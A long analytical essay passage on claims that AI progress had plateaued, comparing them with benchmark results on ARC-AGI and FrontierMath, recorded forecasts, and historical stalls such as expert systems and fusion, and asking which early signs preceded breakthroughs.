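The 20-step calculation cannot separate these possibilities either. A program whose success rate per step rises from 20 to 60 per cent will almost certainly score zero every year on a test of 100 problems, and so will a program that stays at 60 per cent. Only a score for single steps can distinguish them. Barak points out that people often don't know how to break a task into steps before they have solved it. Protein researchers did have an intermediate score, for contact predictions, but that was also flat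 for years.

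## How plateau claims and forecasts about language models have fared

Unlike machine translation and protein structure prediction, language models have never gone ten years without visible progress, but people announced in 2022, 2024 and 2025 that they were levelling off. The critics usually had good evidence that increasing one input, such as model size, was bringing smaller gains than before. They took this for a limit on what the models could do, while developers were starting to exploit another input.

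### Marcus's essay of March 2022

The best-known plateau claim is Gary Marcus's, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). OpenAI had found *scaling laws*, by which language models get predictably better at predicting text as developers add data and computing power. Marcus objected that predicting the next word is not the same as understanding, so the improving scores measured the wrong thing. He also thought the laws might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", and cited DeepMind's finding that models larger than GPT-3 improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

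His remedy was to combine neural networks with symbolic AI. Late in 2021, a purely symbolic program had beaten the best neural one by three to one in a contest at NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map for each game.

The DeepMind model that Marcus cited was Gopher, which had 280 billion weights. Less than three weeks after his essay, DeepMind reported that Chinchilla, a model a quarter of that size, did better with about the same training computation. It did so because it had trained on more than four times as much text. On the MMLU exam, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent and Gopher 60 per cent. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, which accounted for part of the disappointing return. A reader of Marcus's newsletter later pointed out that GPT-4, a significant advance on GPT-3, came out one year after the essay.

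Marcus stands by his essay. He wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would raise the same concerns again, and he told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities. The essay does argue that, and its complaint about unreliable answers has held up well, since language models still invent facts. But its title and its passage on diminishing returns were about the near future of deep learning, and those claims proved wrong within a year.

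### Reports of weaker returns in November 2024

By 2024 the usual way to build a better model was to train a larger one on more text, at a steeply rising cost. That November, Bloomberg reported that three leading companies were getting less for their money. According to TechCentral's version of the report, *Trouble ahead?* (2024), OpenAI had finished a first round of training on a model code-named Orion, which fell short of the performance the company wanted. Futurism summarised the problem as a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. NDTV's version, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, adds that Google's next model was below internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed one of its own. All three companies had trouble finding new, high-quality text written by people.

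*Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024), published on 26 November, concluded that the era of explosive growth in AI "may be coming to an end". Others drew narrower conclusions from the same reports. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* accepted that returns to ever-bigger models were diminishing, but said this might matter less than readers would guess. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, called the talk of an end to scaling "very premature". One of his reasons, in a post that DevX reproduces, was that "scaling inference works & has barely been exploited". *Inference* is the computation a model does to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

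The reports about Orion were accurate. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and few people thought it was a great advance. But OpenAI had already announced o3 on 20 December 2024, about five weeks after Mollick's post, and o3's results came largely from the input he had named.

### Reasoning as a new input

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one if the model has to answer at once. When the model writes out its working first, each step can build on earlier ones, and longer working means more computation.

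Developers can train a model to reason better by giving it problems whose answers a program can check, such as exercises in mathematics or coding. The model writes many solutions to each problem, and the program marks them. Training then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of working that led to right answers more likely. AlphaGo's policy network improved in much the same way. This training needs checkable problems rather than more human text, so the shortage that Bloomberg described hindered it less.

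A model can also attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance of success on one attempt, is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 6 per cent in six attempts and more than 99.99 per cent in 1,024. The extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out a successful one. A program can do this when answers are easy to check. Otherwise, one option is to choose the answer the model gives most often.

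Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30 per cent of attempts and the most common wrong answer in 20 per cent. A vote over a thousand attempts will almost certainly pick the right answer. If the two rates are swapped, the vote will almost certainly pick the wrong answer, and more attempts make that error more likely. More computation at answer time therefore helps most with problems that a model can already solve occasionally.

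### Four years near zero on ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then at Google, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to fill each enclosed area with yellow. The solver then gets a new starting grid and must get every square of the result right. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, and memorised facts are little help.

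According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0 per cent on the ARC-AGI test in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. ARC Prize, which runs the test, notes that programs that simply tried combinations of basic operations could score up to 50 per cent. These years of low scores are the closest language models have come to the long stalls in other fields, although scores on many other tests rose over the same period.

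ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. The model scored 75.7 per cent with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. ARC Prize later used the prices of a similar model to estimate that the first result cost $26 a puzzle and the second $4,560. It had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

Each attempt ran to about 56,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Going from 6 attempts to 1,024 takes a little over seven doublings, so each doubling added only about 1.6 points on average. The first 70 points over GPT-4o must have come mostly from longer and better reasoning within each attempt.

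OpenAI had also trained this version on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize could not tell how much that had helped. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. The Decoder reports that it scored 41 per cent with little computation and 53 per cent with a medium amount.

The size of the jump depends on the baseline. Language models had gained 5 points in four years, or 1.25 a year. At that rate, the rise from 5 to 75.7 per cent would have taken about 57 years, but it took little more than half a year. Scores from other methods, however, were already rising before o3 appeared. ARC Prize announced in December 2024 that entrants in its own competition had raised their best score from 33 to 55.5 per cent in about six months that year. At that pace, another 20 points would have taken less than six months. The comparison is rough, since competitors had far less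 computing power and faced a different set of hidden puzzles.

ARC Prize concluded that no amount of extra computing would have produced these results with GPT-4, and that training the same design on more data was not enough. A sceptic could have correctly said the same six months earlier, but would have been wrong to add that language models could not do such puzzles.

### Harder versions of the test

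ARC Prize was also cautious about the result, and expected o3 to score below 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the next version of its test, which has the same format but harder puzzles. The released o3 scored below 3 per cent. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 0 per cent, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. Anyone who had taken the December result as proof that o3 could handle new puzzles in general had overestimated progress, the opposite mistake to claiming a plateau.

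ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. Players must find out by experiment how each game works and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100 per cent for people and 0.26 per cent for the best AI. The table combines these launch scores with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Version | Low score | High score | Time between them |
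| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0%, GPT-3, 2020 | 87.5%, o3 preview, December 2024 | More than four years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0%, GPT-4.5, March 2025 | 89.2%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | About 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.26%, best model, March 2026 | 99.95%, GPT-6, September 2026 | Just over five months |

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was fast but not immediate. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at under $8 a puzzle. The best entry in that year's open competition, which tightly limits computing power, scored only 24 per cent. A year later the winner scored 91.25 per cent, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

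Many of the newer systems write programs. When o3 came out, ARC Prize guessed that it searched through possible lines of reasoning and used another model to judge them, because reasoning in ordinary language can't be checked by running it. A system that writes its proposed rule as code can run it on the example grids and discard it if the results don't match, which makes large numbers of attempts far more useful.

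*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system. It uses a public model, compressed to run offline on four graphics processors for twelve hours. Several copies of the model write and test programs separately, and another step revises their answers. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Frieder credits many small choices in design and training rather than any single one.

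The low early scores on ARC-AGI-3 came partly from the way ARC Prize ran the test. In July 2026 OpenAI's developers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 did badly at simple games when it had already solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to the standard test software, with which the model lost its earlier reasoning as a game went on. After OpenAI let the model keep that reasoning and condense the older parts when they grew too long, its scores tripled. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

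In September, scores still depended on memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's memory features, but 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which let it keep only the notes it chose to write. Even the lower score was a huge improvement on the spring, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported less than half a per cent for both models. But part of the rise from 0.26 to 99.95 per cent came from a change in test conditions.

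The test's designers also made a wrong forecast. They had expected that an AI system able to finish a game would still need many more moves than a person, but Astra needed fewer moves than the median player on 96 per cent of levels.

Astra also devised a compact code for its notes, with symbols for objects, controls and planned moves. This gives some support to Marcus's 2022 argument that AI would need to manipulate symbols to cope with unfamiliar games. But he had expected engineers to build hybrid systems to do this, whereas Astra made up its notation while playing.

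### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after more than a year of speculation. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. In the New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI did not get much better than this. He argued that companies had turned to refining models after their initial training because larger training runs were bringing smaller gains than before.

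The critics had some grounds, since GPT-5 was a modest step up from o3, which the public had been using for four months. It scored 9.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, below the roughly 16 per cent that xAI's Grok 4 had reached in July. GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4, but users had already seen most of the improvement in the several models OpenAI released in between. When releases are this frequent, each one looks like a small step even if overall progress is fast.

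Newport was right about where the effort had gone, but he underrated how much that second kind of training could still improve models. Eleven months after GPT-5, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. In announcing its next model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credited research on both initial training and training by trial and error. If that is accurate, initial training was still contributing to progress, although people had written it off in 2024.

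### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the benchmark's hardest part as 50 research-level problems, which can take experts weeks. Epoch publishes two of them as samples and tests models on the other 48.

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that in July 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score on FrontierMath, 6.3 per cent, and most leading models scored zero. The top score amounts to three problems out of 48. By October, GPT-5 Pro had solved six, or 13 per cent.

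That month Epoch estimated, in posts reproduced by Lightnews (2025), that GPT-5 would solve less than half of FrontierMath however often it tried. All the models together had solved 57 per cent of the problems at least once. In an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham put the share within reach of "today's models" at less than 70 per cent. His estimate shows the limits of repeated attempts, which don't help with problems the models have no chance of solving. Burnham restricted it to the models of the day, and it would have been wrong within a year if applied to later ones.

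In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and solved the last problem that had defeated every other model, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). Between July and October 2025, the best score had risen by about 6 points, or 25 points a year. At that pace the next 85 points would have taken nearly three and a half years, but they took eleven months. The comparison is rough because the earlier pace is based on only three more solved problems.

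The 2025 and 2026 scores also come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems, so Epoch may have marked some right answers wrong in 2025. In the worst case, every one of these errors made a right answer impossible, and Tier 4 had the same share of them as the whole test. GPT-5 Pro would then have solved about 22 per cent of the sound problems, rather than 13 per cent of all the problems, and most of the rise from 2025 to 2026 would remain.

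### Forecasts recorded in advance

Critics who announce a plateau seldom say what score would prove them wrong. Predictions from forecasting contests and surveys are easier to check because participants give a number before the result is known.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on several tests from Hypermind, a company that runs prediction contests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions, many about politics and economics. Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers since 2016.

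| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Best score on MATH by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Best score on MMLU by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Accuracy on images altered to fool a network, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Chance of an AI gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | Gold-level score in July 2025 |
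| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% | The same |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Date when a robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Not by 2022 |

MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model had scored 6.9 per cent when Hypermind's contest began, and the forecasters did not expect a score of 50 per cent until 2025. Google's Minerva reached that score at the end of June 2022, less than four months after Marcus's essay. Google had further trained an existing model on scientific and mathematical text, and took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. With one attempt, Minerva scored 33.6 per cent, so a third of its final score came from extra computation at answer time, two and a half years before o3 made the use of such computation widely known.

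In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind models of the same general kind as o3 each solved five of the six olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Superforecasters had given this a 2 per cent chance. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, so this miss alone is weak evidence against their judgment. But they had also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and people who worked on AI had given a gold medal almost four times the probability. Superforecasters are good at extrapolating from the past, and in 2022 there was almost no record of models trained to reason.

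The AI researchers in Grace's surveys also revised their forecasts late. They estimated the year by which there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined estimate was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, a little over a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. It is too early to check either forecast, but a 13-year shift in that time suggests that many respondents had not expected what they saw that year.

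Some of the older answers turned out to be wrong. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, in about 2050. By November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

Forecasts over a few months can be more modest. In a small market on the prediction site Manifold, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4 by December 31st 2025?*, traders at one point put the chance of a score between 10 and 20 per cent at 61 per cent. GPT-5 Pro scored 13 per cent, within that range. The market ended before most of the rise in scores, so it doesn't test whether traders would have foreseen it.

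More recent expert forecasts will take longer to resolve. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing the views of a standing panel of AI experts. On average, the experts gave a 23 per cent chance to the fastest of three scenarios for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself.

### Overconfident forecasts and slower areas

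Forecasters have also been too optimistic, as they were in the table's forecasts about laundry and altered images. Progress on altered images almost stopped. In a better-known example, which opens Marcus's 2022 essay, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. By Marcus's account, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist six years later. Hinton based his forecast on rapid progress in reading images, but radiologists also use a patient's written history, and a mistake can be fatal.

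Progress has also been uneven between models. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who knew only models of that class would think AI was still helpless in unfamiliar games. The strongest models also differ from one another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra set a record on Epoch's combined mathematics score but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's combined software score.

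The mathematician Daniel Litt said in an Epoch interview in January 2026 that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time. Results on unsolved problems are so far consistent with that. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) introduced a test of 68 problems that Paul Erdős left behind and that were still open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's list of solutions, which includes any by people working without AI, had reached 17 that autumn. Solving a quarter of the problems in a few months is fast for questions at least thirty years old, but it is far below the near-perfect score on Tier 4.

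In November 2026, Quanta Magazine described another area where AI was making limited progress, the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in whole numbers and fractions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

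## How often stalls end abruptly and which signs come first

Mathematicians who search for elliptic curves of high rank cannot tell whether they are in a slow stretch or close to a limit. People in other stalled fields face the same doubt, and many look to famous breakthroughs for an answer. Those cases are a poor guide to how often stalls end, because people remember them for the breakthroughs that ended them.

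### Hindsight selection

Imagine 180 fields that have each stalled for ten years. Someone records what most experts in each field expect, then checks those expectations ten years later. The counts are invented.

| | Abrupt success within ten years | No such success | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most experts pessimistic | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Most experts hopeful | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Where most experts were pessimistic, they were right in 144 fields out of 160, or nine times in ten. A historian who studies only the 24 fields that had breakthroughs would miss this. Most experts had been pessimistic in 16 of those 24, so experts would seem to be wrong two times in three. Breakthroughs were also four times as likely in fields where most experts were hopeful as in fields where most were pessimistic, so expert opinion was informative.

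If 4 fields had stayed stalled instead of 144, the pessimists would have been wrong in 16 fields out of 20, but the historian's collection of breakthroughs would be the same. Success stories therefore can't show how many fields stayed stalled. Those fields are hard to find because researchers drift away from them and few people write their history.

### The AI Impacts study

The AI Impacts study of technological progress examines far more cases than the few usually cited. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt advances, some by offering a bounty, and found usable data on 37 trends by Grace's count (38 on the project's results page). A researcher judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, since a jump in sparse or noisy data may mean little.

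Ten events, none of them in computing, passed that test and were each worth more than a century of earlier progress. They were an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and the 1987 superconductor.

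AI Impacts found at least one such jump in 32 per cent of the trends, counting over their whole histories, some of them thousands of years long. The average trend had about one jump per thousand years, or roughly a 1 per cent chance in any given decade. The researchers warn that these figures are not estimates of how common jumps are, because they picked trends likely to contain them.

Large jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. AI Impacts (2015) sorted the trends by type and counted every jump equal to at least ten years of previous progress. Features of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend. Measures of how well a product does its main job, which are closer to a headline score, averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps reached a century, although there were only six such trends. Anyone with enough money can build an outsized ship. The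 *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship and lost money for years. That jump represents about 400 years of progress if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years if they had been growing hyperbolically, which fits the data better.

The study's list of ten large discontinuities is also an imperfect guide to how stalls end, because a stall can end without one. AlexNet and AlphaGo were both turning points, but neither would come close to making the list.

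Two of the ten events were nevertheless foreseeable, because a vehicle's speed counted towards the record only once it could cross an ocean. Aeroplanes improved for sixteen years before one could cross the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' first machine would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it had had the range. The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted a huge jump in the record.

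Grace also noticed that fast progress tends to continue after a jump. The pace of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the first jump in a field after a long stall is a reason to expect more fast progress. AlQuraishi interpreted the 2018 protein results this way.

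### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

AI has some real cases for the other column of the table. In the 1970s a small group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that chose antibiotics by applying several hundred rules drawn from specialists. In a blind test, its choices were at least as good as the specialists'. Companies bought similar programs in the early 1980s, and many people expected them to spread to most expert work.

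Critics correctly replied that the programs were brittle outside their narrow subjects and that somebody had to write and maintain every rule. Digital Equipment Corporation's program for checking computer orders grew to thousands of rules, and its staff had to keep rewriting them as the products changed. Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, accumulated millions of statements without becoming a general reasoner. As of 2026, rule-based programs still calculate taxes and flag dangerous combinations of drugs, but none has become an all-round expert. Language models, which learned from text, now give expert-level answers in many subjects. Pessimism about the rules was permanently right, but pessimism about reaching the goal by any method stopped being right after more than thirty years.

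Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 with roughly $400 million in government funding over about ten years. It aimed to build computers that could reason, converse and translate by drawing logical conclusions on many processors at once. The engineers built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, but the machines could not converse or translate as planned. By the time the main project ended in 1992, ordinary computers had become so fast that the special hardware had little advantage. As of 2026, computers can converse and translate, and they use many processors at once to do it. These processors were developed from graphics chips, and they run neural networks instead of deducing facts from rules.

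### Controlled fusion

Fusion is the hardest of the comparison cases to classify because its status depends on the measure used. A fusion reactor must heat light atoms until they merge and release energy. The *gain* is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel, so a gain above 1 means the fuel released more energy than it received.

For decades researchers have also followed an intermediate score, the *triple product*, which multiplies the fuel's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. In *tokamaks*, ring-shaped machines that confine hot fuel with magnets, the triple product rose by a factor of thousands between the 1960s and the 1990s, then stopped rising. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) shows that an American tokamak still held the triple-product record it set in 1996, and that the European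 machine JET still held the tokamak record for gain, about two-thirds, set in 1997.

Part of this stall came from what the experiments were designed to do and which machines were available. JET's last campaigns reached gains of only 0.33 and 0.37, but their purpose was to sustain long pulses and prepare for ITER, a much larger international machine. ITER is still under construction. Its builders lowered the seventh of nine main sections into place in late November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and the last two are due by mid-2027.

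Meanwhile the National Ignition Facility in California passed a gain of 1 with a different method, firing lasers at a small fuel capsule. It reached 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025. But this gain counts only the laser light delivered to the target as input, and the lasers draw more than a hundred times as much energy from the grid. Even the best shot therefore released less than 5 per cent as much energy as it drew from the grid.

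The triple product was a poor guide to all this. Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but nothing makes up for a low temperature. Wurzel and Hsu describe one experiment whose triple product matched the level they associate with a gain of 1 in a tokamak, although its fuel was only about an eighth as hot as that level assumes. In the laser experiments, the triple product falls in the best shots because fuel that burns well blows itself apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, had already cautioned that such physics is only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes a commercial power source.

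The pessimists are still right about fusion electricity. As of November 2026, nobody had built a reactor that generates more power than it consumes (nuclear-news, *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme*, 2026). The European Commission published a fusion strategy in December with a 2034 deadline, but Feore (2026) explains in *Brussels bets on fusion power* that the deadline is for rules, industry and finance to be ready, not for generating power.

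### Hanson's survey of AI researchers

Asking specialists how far they have come might seem a better guide than collecting cases. The economist Robin Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, tried it in August 2012. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that in twenty years his old area had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. Other veterans at the same conference roughly agreed, and over the next five years he put the question to specialists he met elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* tabulates the answers, including these:

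| Year of answer | Field | Distance covered in twenty years | Change of pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None |
| 2013 | Language processing | 20% | Not recorded |
| 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster |
| 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster |
| 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster |

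At a constant rate, a field that has covered 5 per cent of the distance to its goal in twenty years needs another 380 years, and one that has covered 10 per cent needs another 180. Hanson concluded that at current rates AI probably had at least a century to go, and perhaps many centuries.

He asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier. This was sensible, because anyone looking back can pick out an area that made great progress. But he averaged progress over the whole period, which hides any acceleration. Suppose a field has covered 5 per cent of the distance in twenty years, and its yearly gain doubles every five years. If the doubling continues, the other 95 per cent will take about 21 years, rather than the 380 implied by the average rate.

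Hanson asked about acceleration, and the later answers included a warning sign. Three of the four people who reported a faster pace answered in 2015 or 2016, and all three dated it to the previous two to five years, soon after the breakthroughs in speech and image recognition. AI Impacts' summary still mentions only one report of acceleration, probably because nobody updated it as answers came in.

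AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies Hanson's arithmetic to a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The result depends heavily on how long the respondents had been in their fields.

| Respondents | Median date for human-level AI implied by their answers |
| --- | --- |
| Hanson's survey, at least 20 years in the field | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years (8 people) | 2162 |
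| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38 people) | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years (69 people) | 2044 |

Veterans' averages included slow years that newcomers had not seen. Newcomers may also overrate what they have witnessed, but 67 per cent of all respondents in 2016 thought progress in their field was accelerating. Most of the implied dates for human-level ability are too distant to check, but the two for language, 2093 and 2196, look far too late now that language models routinely translate, summarise and answer questions.

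In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) had already pointed out that researchers were forecasting human-level AI in thirty or forty years while reporting progress that implied it would take centuries. One explanation she considered was that Hanson's small sample happened to include slow fields or people who were hard to impress.

### Five candidate signs

Acceleration is hard to use as a leading sign in a stalled field because, by definition, the headline score has not begun to accelerate. Other signs might come earlier, and they can be tested on five successes: speech recognition (which turned in 2011), object recognition (2012), neural translation and Go (both 2015–16), and protein structure (2018–20). Language models are excluded because they never had a clear stall.

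The comparison cases also need fixed dates, because otherwise a sign from any point in fifty years could count. Suitable dates are 1985 for expert systems, 1988 for the Fifth Generation and 1997 for fusion. A sign was a false alarm if it was present in that year and the goal was not reached within ten years.

An intermediate score rose before three of the breakthroughs. Predictions of contacts within proteins became more precise before predictions of protein structures improved, recognition of single speech sounds improved slightly before recognition of words did, and Go programs had been climbing the amateur ranks for decades. Translation and object recognition had no widely followed component score that rose first. But such a score also rose in all three comparison cases: expert systems were doing better on narrow tasks, the Fifth Generation machines were performing logical inferences faster,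 and fusion's triple product had just reached its record.

One way to judge an intermediate score is to ask how much of the final problem a perfect score would solve. A perfect map of the contacts within a protein nearly determines its fold. But even with unlimited speed at logical deduction, someone would still have to write the rules, and even with an excellent fusion triple product, engineers would still have to build an affordable power plant. People could have asked this question at the time, though protein specialists would have disagreed about the answer.

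A new method that could use a neglected input appeared before all five turns. Neural networks could use graphics processors and large collections of examples, better statistics used protein sequences, and tree search used extra processors in Go. In speech, though, the advantage became clear only with the result that marked the turn. The sign also fits expert systems, which drew on specialists' knowledge that earlier programs had lacked, and the Fifth Generation, which was designed for parallel processors. One can now object that specialists' time never gets cheaper and that slow deduction was not the main obstacle, but many well-informed people would have disputed both points in 1985.

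Small teams made quick gains with a new method before four of the turns: two graduate students in speech, a few researchers in translation, Jinbo Xu's group in protein contacts, and the two researchers who built darkforest in Go. Object recognition is a miss, because the small-team successes of 2010 and 2011 were with digits and traffic signs. MYCIN was a false alarm, as was the 1954 translation demonstration, which is outside the eight cases. The speech hybrids of the 1990s came well over a decade too early.

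Before every breakthrough except the one in speech, the same general method had recently succeeded in a similar field. These four cases are weaker evidence than four independent cases would be, because they all follow from the success of deep neural networks. Someone applying the same rule to AI in 1985 would have expected expert systems to succeed in every field because they had succeeded in medicine, and that success also encouraged the Fifth Generation's planners.

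A well-funded outsider, DeepMind, arrived before the turns in Go and protein structure. But Microsoft and Google were already working on speech and translation, and a university group won the image contest. In the comparison cases, Japan's government and many American companies were just as well funded. This sign is also hard to see in time. DeepMind kept AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui secret for three months, and most protein researchers learned how good AlphaFold was from the contest results.

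| Sign | Hits out of 5 | Misses | False alarms out of 3 | Visible at the time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising intermediate score | 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes, to specialists |
| New method uses a neglected input | 5 | 0 | 2 | In four of the five successes |
| Small teams gain quickly | 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes, in published papers |
| Same method succeeds in a similar field | 4 | 1 | 2 | Yes, widely |
| Well-funded outsider arrives | 2 | 3 | 2 | Often only with the result |

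Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, offers some support from other technologies. He found that lesser-known advances, often following a long stagnation, usually came before the famous one, as intense flash lamps did before the laser. First versions were also nearly always poor. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took about a day to send a couple of short messages and failed within three weeks. A poor first result is therefore weak evidence against a method. Neural translation fits this pattern, since it still trailed the older systems in one 2015 test.

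Korzekwa adds that experts usually disagreed about which methods would work right up to the moment of success. That is a good reason not to wait for agreement, but disagreement doesn't show that success is near, because experts also disagree in fields that stay stuck. He drew most of his examples from the AI Impacts collection, which is biased towards jumps, and he estimated about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of his patterns was mostly wrong.

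### How much eight cases can support

Quick gains by small teams have the best record of the five signs, with four hits and one false alarm, but chance could explain it. The sign appeared in five of the eight cases. There are 56 ways to choose five cases from eight, and 16 of them include at least four successes, so a sign unrelated to the outcome would do this well 29 per cent of the time. With five signs to try, one of them is quite likely to do so by chance. Reclassifying a single case, such as by counting traffic signs as object recognition, would also change the ranking.

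Hindsight selection matters here too, because five of the eight cases are successes, which is surely far above the share among real stalls. Suppose that one stall in ten ends within ten years, and that the small-team sign appears before 80 per cent of successes and in a third of the other stalls. Among 100 stalls, it would appear in 8 of the 10 that end and 30 of the 90 that do not. A field with the sign would have a 21 per cent chance of success (8 in 38). That is about twice the 10 per cent rate for all stalls, enough to justify paying attention, but the stall would still probably continue.

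These cases are therefore enough to support a list of things to look for and to rule out a few confident claims, such as that a rising component score means success is close, but not enough to support a numerical rule. Whoever scores the cases also knows how they ended, which affects which early papers look like signs.

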